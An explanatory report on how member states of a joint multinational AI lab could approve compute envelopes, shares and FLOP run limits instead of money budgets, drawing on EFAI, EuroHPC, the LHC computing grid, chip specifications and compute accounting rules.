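# Compute Allocations Instead of Money as the Budget That Member States Approve in a Joint AI Lab

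## A joint AI lab and the budget its member states approve

A joint AI lab is a research organisation that several governments fund and oversee together to develop advanced AI. The usual model is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, whose member states share the cost of machines that none of them would build alone. Many proposals are called "CERN for AI". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) groups the idea with CERN, the International Space Station and the ITER fusion reactor, whose fixed costs are too high for a university and sometimes for a country.

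The lab's purpose is much less settled. Sastry and colleagues mention that it could lend computing resources to any large research project, train frontier models (the most capable of their time), work on public goods such as clean energy, or study how to keep AI systems under control. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) distinguishes five concepts of a CERN for AI and reports no consistent opinion on the form, function or purpose of such a body.

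In most versions of a joint AI lab, the member states vote in a common body, here called the council, and a director and staff, here called the management, run the lab between votes. Many of the council's biggest decisions, such as appointing a director or admitting a new member, come up rarely. But the council must approve a budget every year or every few years, or the lab stops. The budget vote is therefore the states' one regular chance to ask the management to justify its plans and to change the course of the work.

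The lab's managers know far more than the states' delegates about which experiments look promising and what each one needs. For this reason, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a blueprint for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes giving the delegates independent expert advisers. It also describes a familiar failure of public institutions, in which people can trace how a sub-project spent its money but can't explain why the larger programme started.

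Budgets in euros or dollars work well for that first kind of tracing. The council could instead approve allocations of computing power, which would let it decide directly how much of the lab's main research instrument each kind of work may use. No known joint lab uses the full version of this scheme.

### What the lab's chips do

*Compute* is the computing work that AI chips do, or the capacity to do it. Most of these chips are GPUs (graphics processing units). A budget can measure compute in two units. A *GPU-hour* is one AI chip reserved for one hour. Public bodies already allocate compute in this unit. OpenEuroLLM (2025), a European language-model project, reported a grant of over 10 million GPU-hours on four public supercomputers. A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. A faster chip performs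 more FLOP in one GPU-hour.

A *training run* is one continuous process of building or improving a model, ending with the finished weights (the numbers that the model learns and that determine its behaviour). Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took on the order of 10^25 FLOP, according to *CERN for AI*, the 2024 report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues that preceded the Centre for Future Generations' blueprint. *Inference* is the use of a finished model, for instance to answer a question. One training run takes far more compute than one inference, but popular models serve so many people that most AI compute went to inference, as Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024.

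The main economic reason for a joint lab is that a training run costs the same however many countries use the result, whereas inference costs rise with the number of users in each country. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues for this reason that mid-sized powers should pool their compute for training. It projects that the cost of the leading training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of the leading cluster of chips from $3 billion to $20.6 billion.

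Two kinds of research compete for the chips. *Capabilities research* aims to make models able to do more, and *safety research* aims to make them less likely to cause harm. Safety research needs compute as well as salaries. Juijn and colleagues give the example of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to find out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, and they think further progress there will take large amounts of compute.

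### Three ways to vote compute

A hypothetical joint lab owns 10,000 AI chips, which supply 80 million GPU-hours a year after repairs and downtime. Under a money budget, its council approves €200 million, including €50 million for safety research. Management hires the safety staff, signs the outside contracts and spends the €50 million as approved, but it gives nearly all the chips to one large capabilities run. As a result, the safety team spends the year waiting for machine time, even though the accounts are correct.

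The council could vote compute in three forms:

- A *compute envelope* is the total GPU-hours or FLOP that a programme may use in a budget period. The council might grant 50 million GPU-hours to capabilities research, 20 million to safety research and 10 million to inference.
- A *compute share* is a fixed percentage of the lab's total compute reserved for one use, say 25% for safety research.
- A *run limit* is the largest single training run that management may start without a new vote, say 10^25 FLOP.

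The envelope partly solves the problem in the example. Once the capabilities programme has used its 50 million GPU-hours, management has to stop it or go back to the council, even if there is money left. But the envelope only sets a maximum. It limits capabilities work without obliging anyone to use the 20 million GPU-hours that the council granted for safety, so those chips could sit idle.

A share grows with the lab. At the start, 25% of the invented lab's compute is also 20 million GPU-hours. If the lab doubles its chips, the safety share rises to 40 million a year, while the envelope stays at 20 million and the money line at €50 million until the council votes again. However, a share does not limit the lab's total compute, so capabilities research can double as well without changing the percentages. The European Union has already granted compute in roughly this form. *Sovereign Compute*,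 a newsletter article, reports a June 2026 award to one consortium of up to 2.5% of the capacity of EuroHPC, the EU's public supercomputing network, for a year. That award gives one outside project access to machines rather than dividing a lab's whole capacity between kinds of research.

Neither form distinguishes many small runs from one very large one, so the council also needs the run limit. Suppose each of the invented lab's chips carries out 4 × 10^14 operations a second on real work. A run of 10^25 FLOP, about the size of GPT-4's, then takes roughly 7 million GPU-hours, or the whole lab for 29 days. The capabilities envelope of 50 million GPU-hours is enough for seven runs of that size, or for a single run of about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, which might produce a model well beyond anything the lab had built before. Under the run limit, management can start the seven smaller runs on its own authority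 but has to ask the council before starting the large one.

A council could try to get the same effect by capping the euros spent on any single run. This works adequately when the lab rents its chips, though the cap allows a larger run whenever rental prices fall. When the lab owns its chips, it receives no invoice for a run except for electricity, so its accountants have to set an internal price for chip time. Management could then fit a larger run under the same cap by lowering that price.

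### What published designs put to a vote

The best-known European design budgets in money. Petropoulos and colleagues repeat the earlier request by Juijn and colleagues for €30–35 billion over three years, about €25 billion of it for data centres. The detailed estimate behind that range comes to €31.5 billion:

| Item | Cost over three years |
|---|---|
| 200,000 Nvidia GB200 "superchips" | €13 billion |
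| Buildings, cooling and other physical infrastructure | €6.5 billion |
| Connections between chips | €5 billion |
| Staff | €4.5 billion |
| Energy | €1.5 billion |
| Other operations | €1 billion |

More than three quarters of this money buys equipment and buildings. Each superchip contains two AI chips, so the lab would have 400,000 chips, which could provide about 3.5 billion GPU-hours a year running continuously. How to divide those hours is arguably the lab's most important research decision, but it hardly shows in the table. Energy is under 5% of the total, and the bill would be much the same whether the chips trained a more capable model or tested an existing one for dangerous behaviour. Juijn and colleagues would have the lab's leadership allocate compute among three to ten work programmes.

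The 2025 blueprint adds a Member Representative Board, with one political representative for each state, that appoints and can replace the executive director. Votes could be weighted partly by each country's investment, and major decisions could require a weighted supermajority. Two expert boards report to the Member Representative Board. The Mission Alignment Board audits strategic matters and advises on the choice of the first programmes. The Scaling and Deployment Board, whose members do not answer to the director, advises on scaling up programmes and on spreading models. The states' representatives then approve "significant scaling and dissemination decisions" but stay out of daily operations.

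This is close to a run limit, but the board's list of powers gives no figure for what counts as significant. Someone would have to decide case by case whether a planned run is large enough to go to the states, and the managers who want to start the run will know the most about it. A threshold in FLOP would mean the decision didn't depend on their judgement.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note from the research organisation Forethought, is more explicit about voting. It offers a plain-English draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the intergovernmental organisation that ran communications satellites. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia,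 New Zealand and four countries essential to chipmaking (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Votes would be based on equity. The United States would hold 52%, the other eight founders together 15%, and countries "in good standing" 10%. Later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would get no vote.

Most decisions need a simple majority. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and, in the main proposal though not in the draft treaty, the consent of two thirds of the founding members. The treaty's list of major decisions includes:

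- which company develops the AGI;
- constraints on the values and rules to which the developers align it;
- when to deploy a model, and when to release its weights;
- whether to pass intellectual property to private companies;
- whether to exclude a would-be member, and which non-members are in good standing;
- amendments to the treaty and its enforcement.

The draft has no clause on the budget or on the size of the project's own training runs. Under its voting rule, decisions not on the list need only a simple majority, which the United States has by itself. Forethought accepts this for most decisions because it makes the project more feasible and quicker to act, but it also means the United States could outvote the other eight founders on the budget every time. Those founders would have a say in whether to deploy a finished model, but their only assured say in whether to train it would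 be the kill switches in the data centres, which are an emergency measure.

Two provisions might still allow some say over training. Forethought wants to sell equity in stages to finance successive training runs, and an investor who dislikes the next run could decline to buy, though another buyer might step in. The draft treaty also calls for a "responsible scaling policy" that two thirds of the votes must approve. A limit on training runs would fit into such a policy, but the draft doesn't specify what the policy should contain.

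Forethought does use compute as a legal measure, but only for training outside the project. Member countries may train a model above 10^27 FLOP outside the project only with the project's approval and under its oversight. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) likewise proposes domestic rules tied to compute, including pre-approvals and reports on data-centre use. A government that can apply such a measure to outside developers could in principle apply it to a lab it partly owns.

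Sastry and colleagues discuss "votes" and "vetoes" over how large amounts of compute are used, which is the nearest published idea to a vote on compute itself. They are thinking of regulators, auditors or an international body rather than a lab's budget meeting, and they call the idea speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios. Their worries still apply to a joint lab. Each holder of a veto could block useful work, and voters need to know enough about a planned run to judge it, although some of the details may be too sensitive to share. They also find "no widespread agreement" about how joint labs in general could be governed.

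### The question a compute vote has to answer

Member states can already use money to influence the lab. Sastry and colleagues point out that participants in a joint lab could withhold investment if they had concerns about its safety. But a cut in contributions may affect the safety team as much as anyone else, and it is slow to take effect once the lab owns its chips. Practice so far does not settle whether compute would work better. In the European Future AI Initiative of December 2026, for instance, the states would supply the GPU-hours, and Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that the lab itself would divide them.

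Voting compute could give the states control that voting money does not. In the invented lab, managers followed the money budget to the letter and still decided by themselves what the chips were for. But Petropoulos and colleagues warn that countries with significant influence over programme funding might favour projects that help their own industries, and a council that hands out GPU-hours programme by programme would face the same temptation. The warning applies much less to a run limit, which leaves the choice of projects to management and involves the states only when a single run gets large. There are also arguments for voting money, since treasuries know how to audit it and compute cannot pay salaries. All three forms of compute vote also depend on the council being able to tell what it got for a GPU-hour or a FLOP.

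## Where states already grant computing time

Governments have long granted computing time to research that several countries share. Three cases bear on a joint AI lab: the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), the EU's supercomputing network EuroHPC, and the computing grid that processes data from CERN's particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). In all three, governments decide how much capacity to provide. They differ more in who divides that capacity and in what happens when someone uses too much or supplies too little. EFAI has not started work, so its column in the table describes plans.

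| | EFAI (planned) | EuroHPC | LHC computing grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | GPU-hours a year | Hours on a given machine, or a percentage of the network's capacity | Processing capacity on a physics benchmark, plus storage |
| Who approves the amount | Each state, through its own procedures | The EU and the states that paid for the machine | Each country's funding agencies |
| Who divides it | The lab | Expert reviewers for ordinary grants, the European Commission for one very large one | Funding agencies between experiments, scientists within each experiment |
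| Overuse or shortfall | Still open | A project normally stops when its hours run out | Experiments may use spare capacity, and cut their plans after a shortfall |

### The European Future AI Initiative

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched EFAI in Paris on 2 December 2026. According to the French presidency's launch statement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), the initiative pools public computing capacity and private investment to create a research lab. The non-profit lab plans to work on models of the physical world, learning methods, simulation and tools that speed up science, but its management will choose the first programmes.

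The states are considering contributing 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years but have not committed to it. In Poland, Super Express's *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* gives the figure as an upper limit, and in Luxembourg, Paperjam's *IA* reports that each state's exact commitment is still to be set.

A hundred million GPU-hours is about ten times OpenEuroLLM's grant, but less than 3% of what the Centre for Future Generations' proposed lab could supply each year. Supplying that many hours in a year would take 12,500 chips if each ran for 8,000 hours, as the invented lab's chips do. The number of FLOP depends on which chips the states offer.

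The location of the chips also matters, because a large training run needs thousands of chips with fast connections between them. Libnanews notes that the value of the hours will depend partly on whether the lab can group enough processors for its most demanding experiments. If each of the seven states supplied an equal share on its own machine, each machine would provide about 1,800 chips. At the speed assumed for the invented lab, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take more than five months on one state's chips, compared with 23 days if all 12,500 were in one place. The launch text doesn't specify the sites or the split between states, so nobody can yet tell whether the lab's chips would be together or spread across several states.

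The states are preparing a European digital infrastructure consortium (EDIC), a legal form that lets several EU countries run digital infrastructure together. The EDIC will own the new lab and pool the states' computing capacity with European-level capacity. The lab will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing hours among them.

An advisory committee will help choose the lab's leadership, set the first scientific priorities and write the rules for allocating the public resources. Its members include Bernhard Schölkopf, a director in Germany's Max Planck network, and Piotr Sankowski, who heads the Polish research institute IDEAS. The researchers and entrepreneurs on it serve in a personal capacity and do not represent the states.

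That leaves the states two obvious ways to exert influence. They could attach conditions when they reserve the hours, and they could write rules into the lab's statutes through the consortium. Nothing in Libnanews' account suggests they plan to reserve hours for a particular kind of research or to limit the size of a run, and safety research is not among the directions it lists.

Private partners have pledged €800 million over five years, part of it in computing time and engineering help. They include the American chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the IT arm of the German retail group Schwarz. The launch text does not give each company's share or the amount the lab will receive in cash. This matters for a vote on compute because any chip time a company gave the lab directly would fall outside the total the states had approved, unless the consortium's rules counted it.

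The total for EFAI's first phase, more than €1 billion, also combines cash with contributions in kind. Subtracting the private pledges leaves about €200 million. If that sum represented the value of all 500 million GPU-hours, each hour would be worth €0.40, far below what cloud companies charge for a recent AI chip. The total may leave out the public hours or count only some of them. If the budget were set in GPU-hours, the states at least wouldn't have to agree on a price per hour.

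The founders expect to start operations in the second quarter of 2027. Before then they have to choose the lab's leadership, set up both bodies and reserve the machine time. They have not announced what happens if a state delivers fewer hours than it promised, for instance because a new supercomputer is late.

### EuroHPC's shared machines

EuroHPC has already solved a problem that EFAI still faces, which is how to divide computing time among those who pay for a machine. The EU and participating states buy supercomputers together. Under EuroHPC's 2021 regulation, the EU's share of the time on a machine is proportional to its share of the cost, up to half for the largest machines. The host country, or the group of countries behind the machine, keeps the rest. On LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, EuroHPC gets half the time, and the countries in the LUMI consortium divide the other half according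 to what each contributed. The purchase settles these shares, so nobody has to vote on them again each year.

Research projects apply for the EU's share of computing time through open calls. Applicants request time on a particular machine, usually in node-hours (a node is one computer within the supercomputer and often holds several AI chips). EuroHPC's Governing Board, on which the Commission and the participating states sit, sets the rules of access but leaves independent experts to judge and rank the applications. Each country runs its own procedure for its own share.

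A project normally can't start new jobs once it has used up its hours, because the machine's scheduling software checks the project's balance. Unused hours usually expire at the end of the grant.

The 2021 regulation also limited one type of use by percentage, capping commercial use at 20% of the EU's time on each machine. Commercial use is fairly easy to recognise because commercial users pay, but a council would find it harder to tell safety research from capabilities research.

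The 2.5% award of June 2026 was made through a more political process. In February, the Commission opened a competition called the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, and it chose a single winner, the EUROPA consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. According to *Sovereign Compute*, EUROPA had to commit to the EU's AI Act, all 24 official EU languages, open-science principles and broad public access to its models. Because a public authority granted compute to one project for a stated purpose, the process was much closer to a vote on a programme than an ordinary call is.

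These conditions mostly concern the finished model and don't limit the training run. The competition called for a large model, one that can exceed 400 billion parameters (weights), according to Clubic's *24 langues, 400 milliards de paramètres* (2026).

Clubic reports that Domyn can use a cluster of 5,760 Blackwell chips, a recent Nvidia design, in addition to the public machines. At 8,000 hours a chip, that is about 46 million GPU-hours a year, nearly half of what all seven EFAI states are considering. If the Commission withdrew the public compute because it disliked the project's progress, EUROPA could still train on Domyn's chips. A joint lab's council would be in the same position if management could rent chips elsewhere or accept them from sponsors.

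### The AI gigafactories

EuroHPC and the participating states are also running the tender for up to seven AI gigafactories, large computing centres where companies, universities and public authorities could train and use AI models. *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the centres could receive up to €10 billion in EU and national funding and are expected to attract at least €20 billion in private investment. Applications closed on 12 November 2026, and decisions are due in early 2027.

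The tender sets the size of the centres in chips. According to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, each smaller project must install at least as many of the most advanced AI processors as Europe's most powerful AI factory has now, then triple its capacity in a second phase. (AI factories are existing European centres that provide computing for AI.) The larger projects must reach at least four times the present level.

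Member states' contributions to the EU's AI gigafactories are set in euros. The EU offers up to €500 million for each of four smaller projects and up to €1 billion for each of three larger ones, €5 billion at most, and the participating states have to match it. Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*, citing Politico, reports that a government does this by committing to buy computing power from its national gigafactory, for at least as much money as the EU puts in. Eighteen of the 27 member states had pledged about €3 billion in total, which is more than the €1 billion needed to match the EU's money in the first phase but well short of the €5 billion needed for both phases.

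When a government promises to spend a fixed sum on compute, the number of GPU-hours it buys depends on the price. If prices are 25% higher than expected, €100 million buys 20% fewer GPU-hours. A government that promises GPU-hours on its own machine must supply them whatever they cost, so the uncertainty is in its spending instead.

New money is also hard to find. The Dutch government wrote in March 2026 that its current budget had no room for the financial obligations of a gigafactory. Nine months later it helped launch EFAI, where the states' proposed contribution is time on public machines. Machine time may be easier to promise than money, at least while the promise isn't binding.

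ITPro's account of the tender lists training, inference and fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model) as intended uses of the gigafactories, without fixing a proportion for any of them. A rule that every gigafactory divide its capacity equally between training and inference would be a compute share in the full sense, but the account includes no such rule. Public money will cover no more than 35% of the total investment, as Antena 3 reports, so private customers will probably take much of the capacity. Governments would then have a direct say mainly over the part they buy.

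### The computing grid for the Large Hadron Collider

Four large experiments at the LHC (ALICE, ATLAS, CMS and LHCb) produce far more data than CERN's data centre can process, so they rely on the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid, which joins roughly 170 computing centres in more than 40 countries. National funding agencies pay for most of these centres.

The agencies pledge processing capacity rather than hours, and measure it in units of a benchmark called HEPscore23, which replaced an older one in 2023. The benchmark measures how fast a computer runs typical particle-physics programs. A centre that pledges 100,000 units has to keep that much capacity available through the year, and it can do so with many slow processors or fewer fast ones. The pledge therefore represents the same amount of computing after the centre replaces its hardware, which a pledge in GPU-hours would not. Centres pledge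 disk and tape storage separately.

The amounts come out of a yearly cycle:

1. Each experiment works out what it will need in the following year, starting from the accelerator's schedule. It estimates how many collisions it will record, how many it has to simulate for comparison, and how many copies of the data it should keep.
2. A scrutiny group examines the requests, along with how the experiments used their earlier capacity. Its members are experts whom the funding agencies nominate, and they can recommend less than an experiment asked for.
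3. The group reports to the Computing Resources Review Board, where the funding agencies meet CERN and the leaders of the experiments twice a year.
4. Each agency pledges an amount for each experiment that it supports, and the centres aim to have the capacity ready by the following April.

A joint AI lab could most usefully copy the second step, by having the council's independent advisers carry it out every year. At the LHC, experts examine the actual requests every year, so the funders don't have to rely on the experiments' own claims about what they need.

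The review board can't force any agency to contribute, because the memorandum of understanding for the grid is not legally binding and each agency decides its own pledge. If the pledges fall short of the requests, the board can press the agencies for more. If they don't provide it, the experiments have to manage with less, which might mean simulating fewer collisions or keeping fewer copies of their data.

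Overuse is hardly a problem. The experiments are free to use processors that would otherwise stand idle, and they have regularly received more processing than the agencies pledged. This is sensible for physics, where idle machines are a waste. The same practice in a joint AI lab would defeat a compute envelope, because the capabilities programme could exceed its limit by using chips that the safety programme had left idle.

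Money still limits how fast computing capacity grows. For years, funding agencies have told the experiments to plan on roughly flat budgets, so growth comes mainly from cheaper hardware. The agencies can use the benchmark units to measure how much computing their money provides, but most have to agree the amount of money nationally before they can pledge anything.

### How close this comes to a vote per programme

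EFAI is the clearest example of states granting a total amount of computing time and letting managers divide it. The LHC agencies come closest of the three to voting on each programme, because they pledge a separate amount for each experiment every year after an independent review. The Commission's award to EUROPA was also for one purpose, but it was a single prize rather than part of a regular budget.

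However, ATLAS is a collaboration with its own members and leadership, and EUROPA is an outside consortium. The scientists or managers of each decide what to run once they have the compute. None of these governments divides one organisation's compute between different kinds of its own research, as a council would if it voted separate amounts for safety and capabilities. A joint lab that followed the LHC's example would probably have to make safety research a separate unit, with a leader who submits its request and an account on the machines that no other programme can draw on.

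Pledges like those for the LHC would be a poor way to limit a programme, because each is a minimum that one country offers, and no agency can stop another from offering more. Physicists don't need this power, since their funders mostly worry about paying for too much computing. Member states of an AI lab, however, might want to limit a capabilities programme that one of them, or a company, would supply with more chips. They would need a ceiling that covers compute from every source and binds all member states, and neither EuroHPC nor the LHC grid has one.

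## How to measure the compute that is approved

A ceiling that binds every member state has to allow the same amount of computing on every machine, and a ceiling in plain GPU-hours doesn't. If the EFAI states supplied the 100 million GPU-hours a year that they are considering, the lab could do about seven times as much computing on Nvidia's B200 chips as on Nvidia's older A100s.

### From GPU-hours to FLOP

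Four quantities determine how much computing a group of chips does:

FLOP = number of chips × maximum operations per second × utilisation × seconds

The number of chips and the time are easy to establish, because their product is the number of GPU-hours. One hundred million GPU-hours is about 11,400 chips running without pause for a year. Multiplying the GPU-hours by 3,600, the number of seconds in an hour, gives 3.6 × 10^11 chip-seconds.

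The maximum speed depends on the chip and on the numerical precision, which is the number of bits used for each number. Training commonly uses a 16-bit format called BF16. Shorter numbers are less exact but faster to process. Nvidia rates its H100 chip at 1,979 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 3,958 trillion with 8-bit numbers.

Both figures are twice the theoretical maximum for an ordinary training run because they assume sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip some of the zeros in a model whose developer has set many weights to zero. According to a footnote in Nvidia's H100 data sheet, speeds without sparsity are half as high, which leaves about 990 trillion at 16 bits. The same data sheet lists a plug-in card version of the H100 that is about a quarter slower, so the chip's name doesn't fully specify its speed.

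Nvidia also rates some chips with sparsity and others without. An October 2025 data sheet lists the B200 at 4,500 trillion operations a second with sparsity. Nvidia's current product page lists a preliminary 4,000 trillion for the newer Rubin chip, without sparsity. A delegate who compared the two numbers would conclude that Rubin is slower, when it is almost twice as fast.

Utilisation is the fraction of the maximum speed that a real workload achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips wait for data from memory, for results from other chips, and for engineers to restart failed machines. At 40% utilisation, the calculation for the H100 runs as follows:

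1. 3.6 × 10^11 chip-seconds × 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second = 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP at maximum speed.
2. 3.6 × 10^26 × 0.4 = 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP of real work.

The table repeats this calculation for four chips. The A100's speed comes from Nvidia's data sheet (2021). The last column shows how many training runs of 10^25 FLOP the same 100 million GPU-hours would cover.

| Chip | Maximum speed at 16 bits, without sparsity (trillion operations a second) | FLOP from 100 million GPU-hours at 40% utilisation | Runs of 10^25 FLOP |
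|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4.5 × 10^25 | 4 |
| H100 | 990 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 14 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 3.2 × 10^26 | 32 |
| Rubin (preliminary) | 4,000 | 5.8 × 10^26 | 57 |

Utilisation of 40% is reasonable for a large, well-run training job but too high for most other work. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% for the main training of Chinese models on the H800, a chip with the H100's maximum speed but slower memory and connections. For reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed, it assumes 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. At 15% utilisation, 100 million hours on H100s would yield 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP, only slightly more than the same hours on A100s at 40%. The lab's engineering can therefore affect how much computation it gets from its hours nearly as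 much as a generation of chips does.

### What the envelope is worth in money

By mid-October 2026, one hour on an H100 cost $2.74 in an index of actual transactions and $3.53 at the median advertised rate, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At those prices, 100 million H100-hours would cost $274 million or $353 million. At the new list price of Nebius, a company that rents out AI chips, they would cost $450 million. A council that wanted to state the value of its approved compute in money would have to specify which price it used.

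The budget could cite a published price index. S&P Global Energy has started daily price assessments for the H100, H200, B200 and B300 under its Platts brand, which has long supplied reference prices for commodities such as natural gas. But these assessments cover on-demand and interruptible capacity in the United States, and a European lab would more likely sign a contract for a year or longer.

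Denain and Wu turn the FLOP formula round to estimate what a training run costs:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (maximum operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

A run of 10^25 FLOP on H100s at 40% utilisation takes about 7 million GPU-hours, which cost $19 million at the transaction price. This excludes the cost of prior experiments, staff and data.

The same formula shows how much the compute bought by a fixed money budget can change. Suppose a council approves $100 million for rented chips. The table uses one-year contract prices from SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* and Nebius's list prices from Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. List prices are higher than contract prices, so only rows with the same type of price can be compared over time.

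| Chip and type of price | Price per GPU-hour | GPU-hours for $100 million | FLOP at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract, October 2025 | $1.70 | 59 million | 8.4 × 10^25 |
| H100, one-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | 43 million | 6.1 × 10^25 |
| H100, list price until September 2026 | $3.85 | 26 million | 3.7 × 10^25 |
| H100, list price from October 2026 | $4.50 | 22 million | 3.2 × 10^25 |
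| B200, list price from October 2026 | $8.50 | 12 million | 3.8 × 10^25 |

A $100 million budget written in October 2025 would have bought 28% fewer H100-hours five months later because contract prices rose, even though no one had voted to cut it. If the lab had switched to B200s in October 2026, it would have got 47% fewer GPU-hours but 20% more FLOP, so a delegate who looked only at the hours would have thought the programme had lost nearly half its compute.

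Renting chips became more expensive in 2026, so the same money bought less compute, even though chips usually lose value as they age. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites rental prices that had risen since January by 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200. The size of the rise is less certain than its direction, because figures from another data firm, Silicon Data, in the Russian-language article *Какая амортизация GPU* (2026), show the B200 rising only from just under $5 in January to between $5.50 and $5.80 in August. Customers renewing multi-year rentals of the generation that includes the H100 agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, as Nvidia's finance chief told investors in Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026).

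Prices can also drop quickly. In late November, Benzinga's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* (2026) reported cuts of up to 35% on the generation that includes the B200. If the council had approved a sum of money as the limit on capabilities research, a 35% price cut would have let the lab buy 54% more GPU hours within that limit.

### Choosing a unit

The council could approve compute in plain GPU-hours, hours converted to a reference chip, FLOP, or a percentage. Ministers should be able to understand the unit, an auditor should be able to check it, and it should keep its meaning when the lab changes its hardware.

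| Unit | Can ministers understand it? | Can an auditor check it? | Does it survive a change of hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | Yes, as machine time | Yes, from the records of the scheduling software | No |
| Reference-chip hours | Yes, with one conversion table | Yes, if independent experts set the conversion rates | Yes, while the rates are up to date |
| FLOP | With difficulty | Partly, because utilisation has to be measured or estimated | Yes |
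| Percentage share | Yes, easily | Only if the resolution defines the total | The percentage does, the amount doesn't |

FLOP is the most exact unit but the hardest to debate, because 10^25 and 10^26 look almost the same on paper even though the second is ten times the first. Sastry and colleagues describe computing power as easy to measure, report and verify, which is right for chips and hours but too optimistic for FLOP. The lab's scheduling software already records chips and hours. FLOP also depends on utilisation, which a list of reservations doesn't show, so an auditor has to rely on measurements that management takes during the run.

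The auditor can check the compute used to train a language model in a second way. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per token (a word or piece of a word) for each weight in use. A model that uses 400 billion weights and reads 10 trillion tokens needs about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If the chip records imply three times as much, the auditor can ask what the rest of the time was for. The two figures will never match exactly, because chips often calculate intermediate results twice to save memory. A resolution has to specify whether those repeated operations count.

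Even a percentage can mislead badly when a lab has both old and new machines. Suppose a lab has 5,000 A100s and 5,000 B200s, and the council reserves 25% of GPU-hours for safety research. Management can satisfy the vote by giving the safety team 2,500 A100s, which provide only 6% of the lab's computing capacity, measured by maximum speed. The share has to be a percentage of converted hours, and the team also needs access to the newer chips, since some experiments won't fit on the old ones.

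Reference-chip hours are the best compromise for envelopes and shares, and they are close to a measure that analysts already use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the capacity of five leading developers in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same amount of computing. It estimates that OpenAI used 1.74 million at the end of 2025 (90% interval: 1.25 million to 2.19 million). If EFAI's 100 million hours were on H100s, they would be less than 1% of that capacity.

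The interval is wide because OpenAI discloses little. A council with access to its own lab's records would face less uncertainty. OpenAI reports its capacity in electrical power, which grew about ninefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute, measured in H100-equivalents, grew 17-fold over the same period. A council that approved compute in megawatts would have missed almost half of that growth.

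The run limit should still be in FLOP. It concerns the size of one job, which is the same number of FLOP whether the lab finishes it in a month on old chips or in a week on new ones. Management would calculate the figure before starting the run, and the council's advisers would check it against the planned model and data.

### What counts against the vote

A unit is useful only if the resolution also defines what management has to count. A vote on final training runs alone would miss most of the research, although they are the natural candidate. Epoch AI's analysis of OpenAI's spending defines the final run as the one that produces the released model, and leaves out the experimental runs that prepare for it. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. For two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, the figures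 were 12.3% and 22.6% over periods from mid-2024 to September 2025.

These estimates have wide margins of error because Denain and Wu had to infer much of the training compute. MiniMax's figure drops to 12.2% without its video models, whose training compute is especially uncertain. The estimates also measure money rather than operations. Experiments tend to use chips less fully than final runs do, so the final runs' share would probably be larger if measured in FLOP. Even so, all three companies spent more than three quarters of their research budgets on other work, including small trials, synthetic data and unreleased models.

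*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) has the most detailed set of counting rules. It was written for regulators, who want to know how much compute went into a particular model. A council would need that figure for its run limit. For an envelope it needs a simpler figure, the total time each programme kept chips unavailable to others. Several activities therefore need two counting rules, one for the run limit and one for the envelope.

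**Failed runs.** An envelope should include every hour that a programme reserves, whether or not the work succeeds, because nobody else could use the chips during that time. For the run limit, Casper and colleagues object to leaving out discarded branches, which are versions of a model that the developer trains for a while and then drops. If these were left out, management could train five branches, keep the best and report only a fraction of the compute used to find it.

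The scheduling software can add up the compute used by small experiments without anyone writing a report on each. The resolution might require a separate entry only for runs above 10^23 FLOP, which is about 70,000 hours on an H100 at 40% utilisation. It also has to treat a series of runs as one run if each starts from the weights of the one before. Otherwise, management could split a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP into ten pieces and keep each one below a limit of 10^25.

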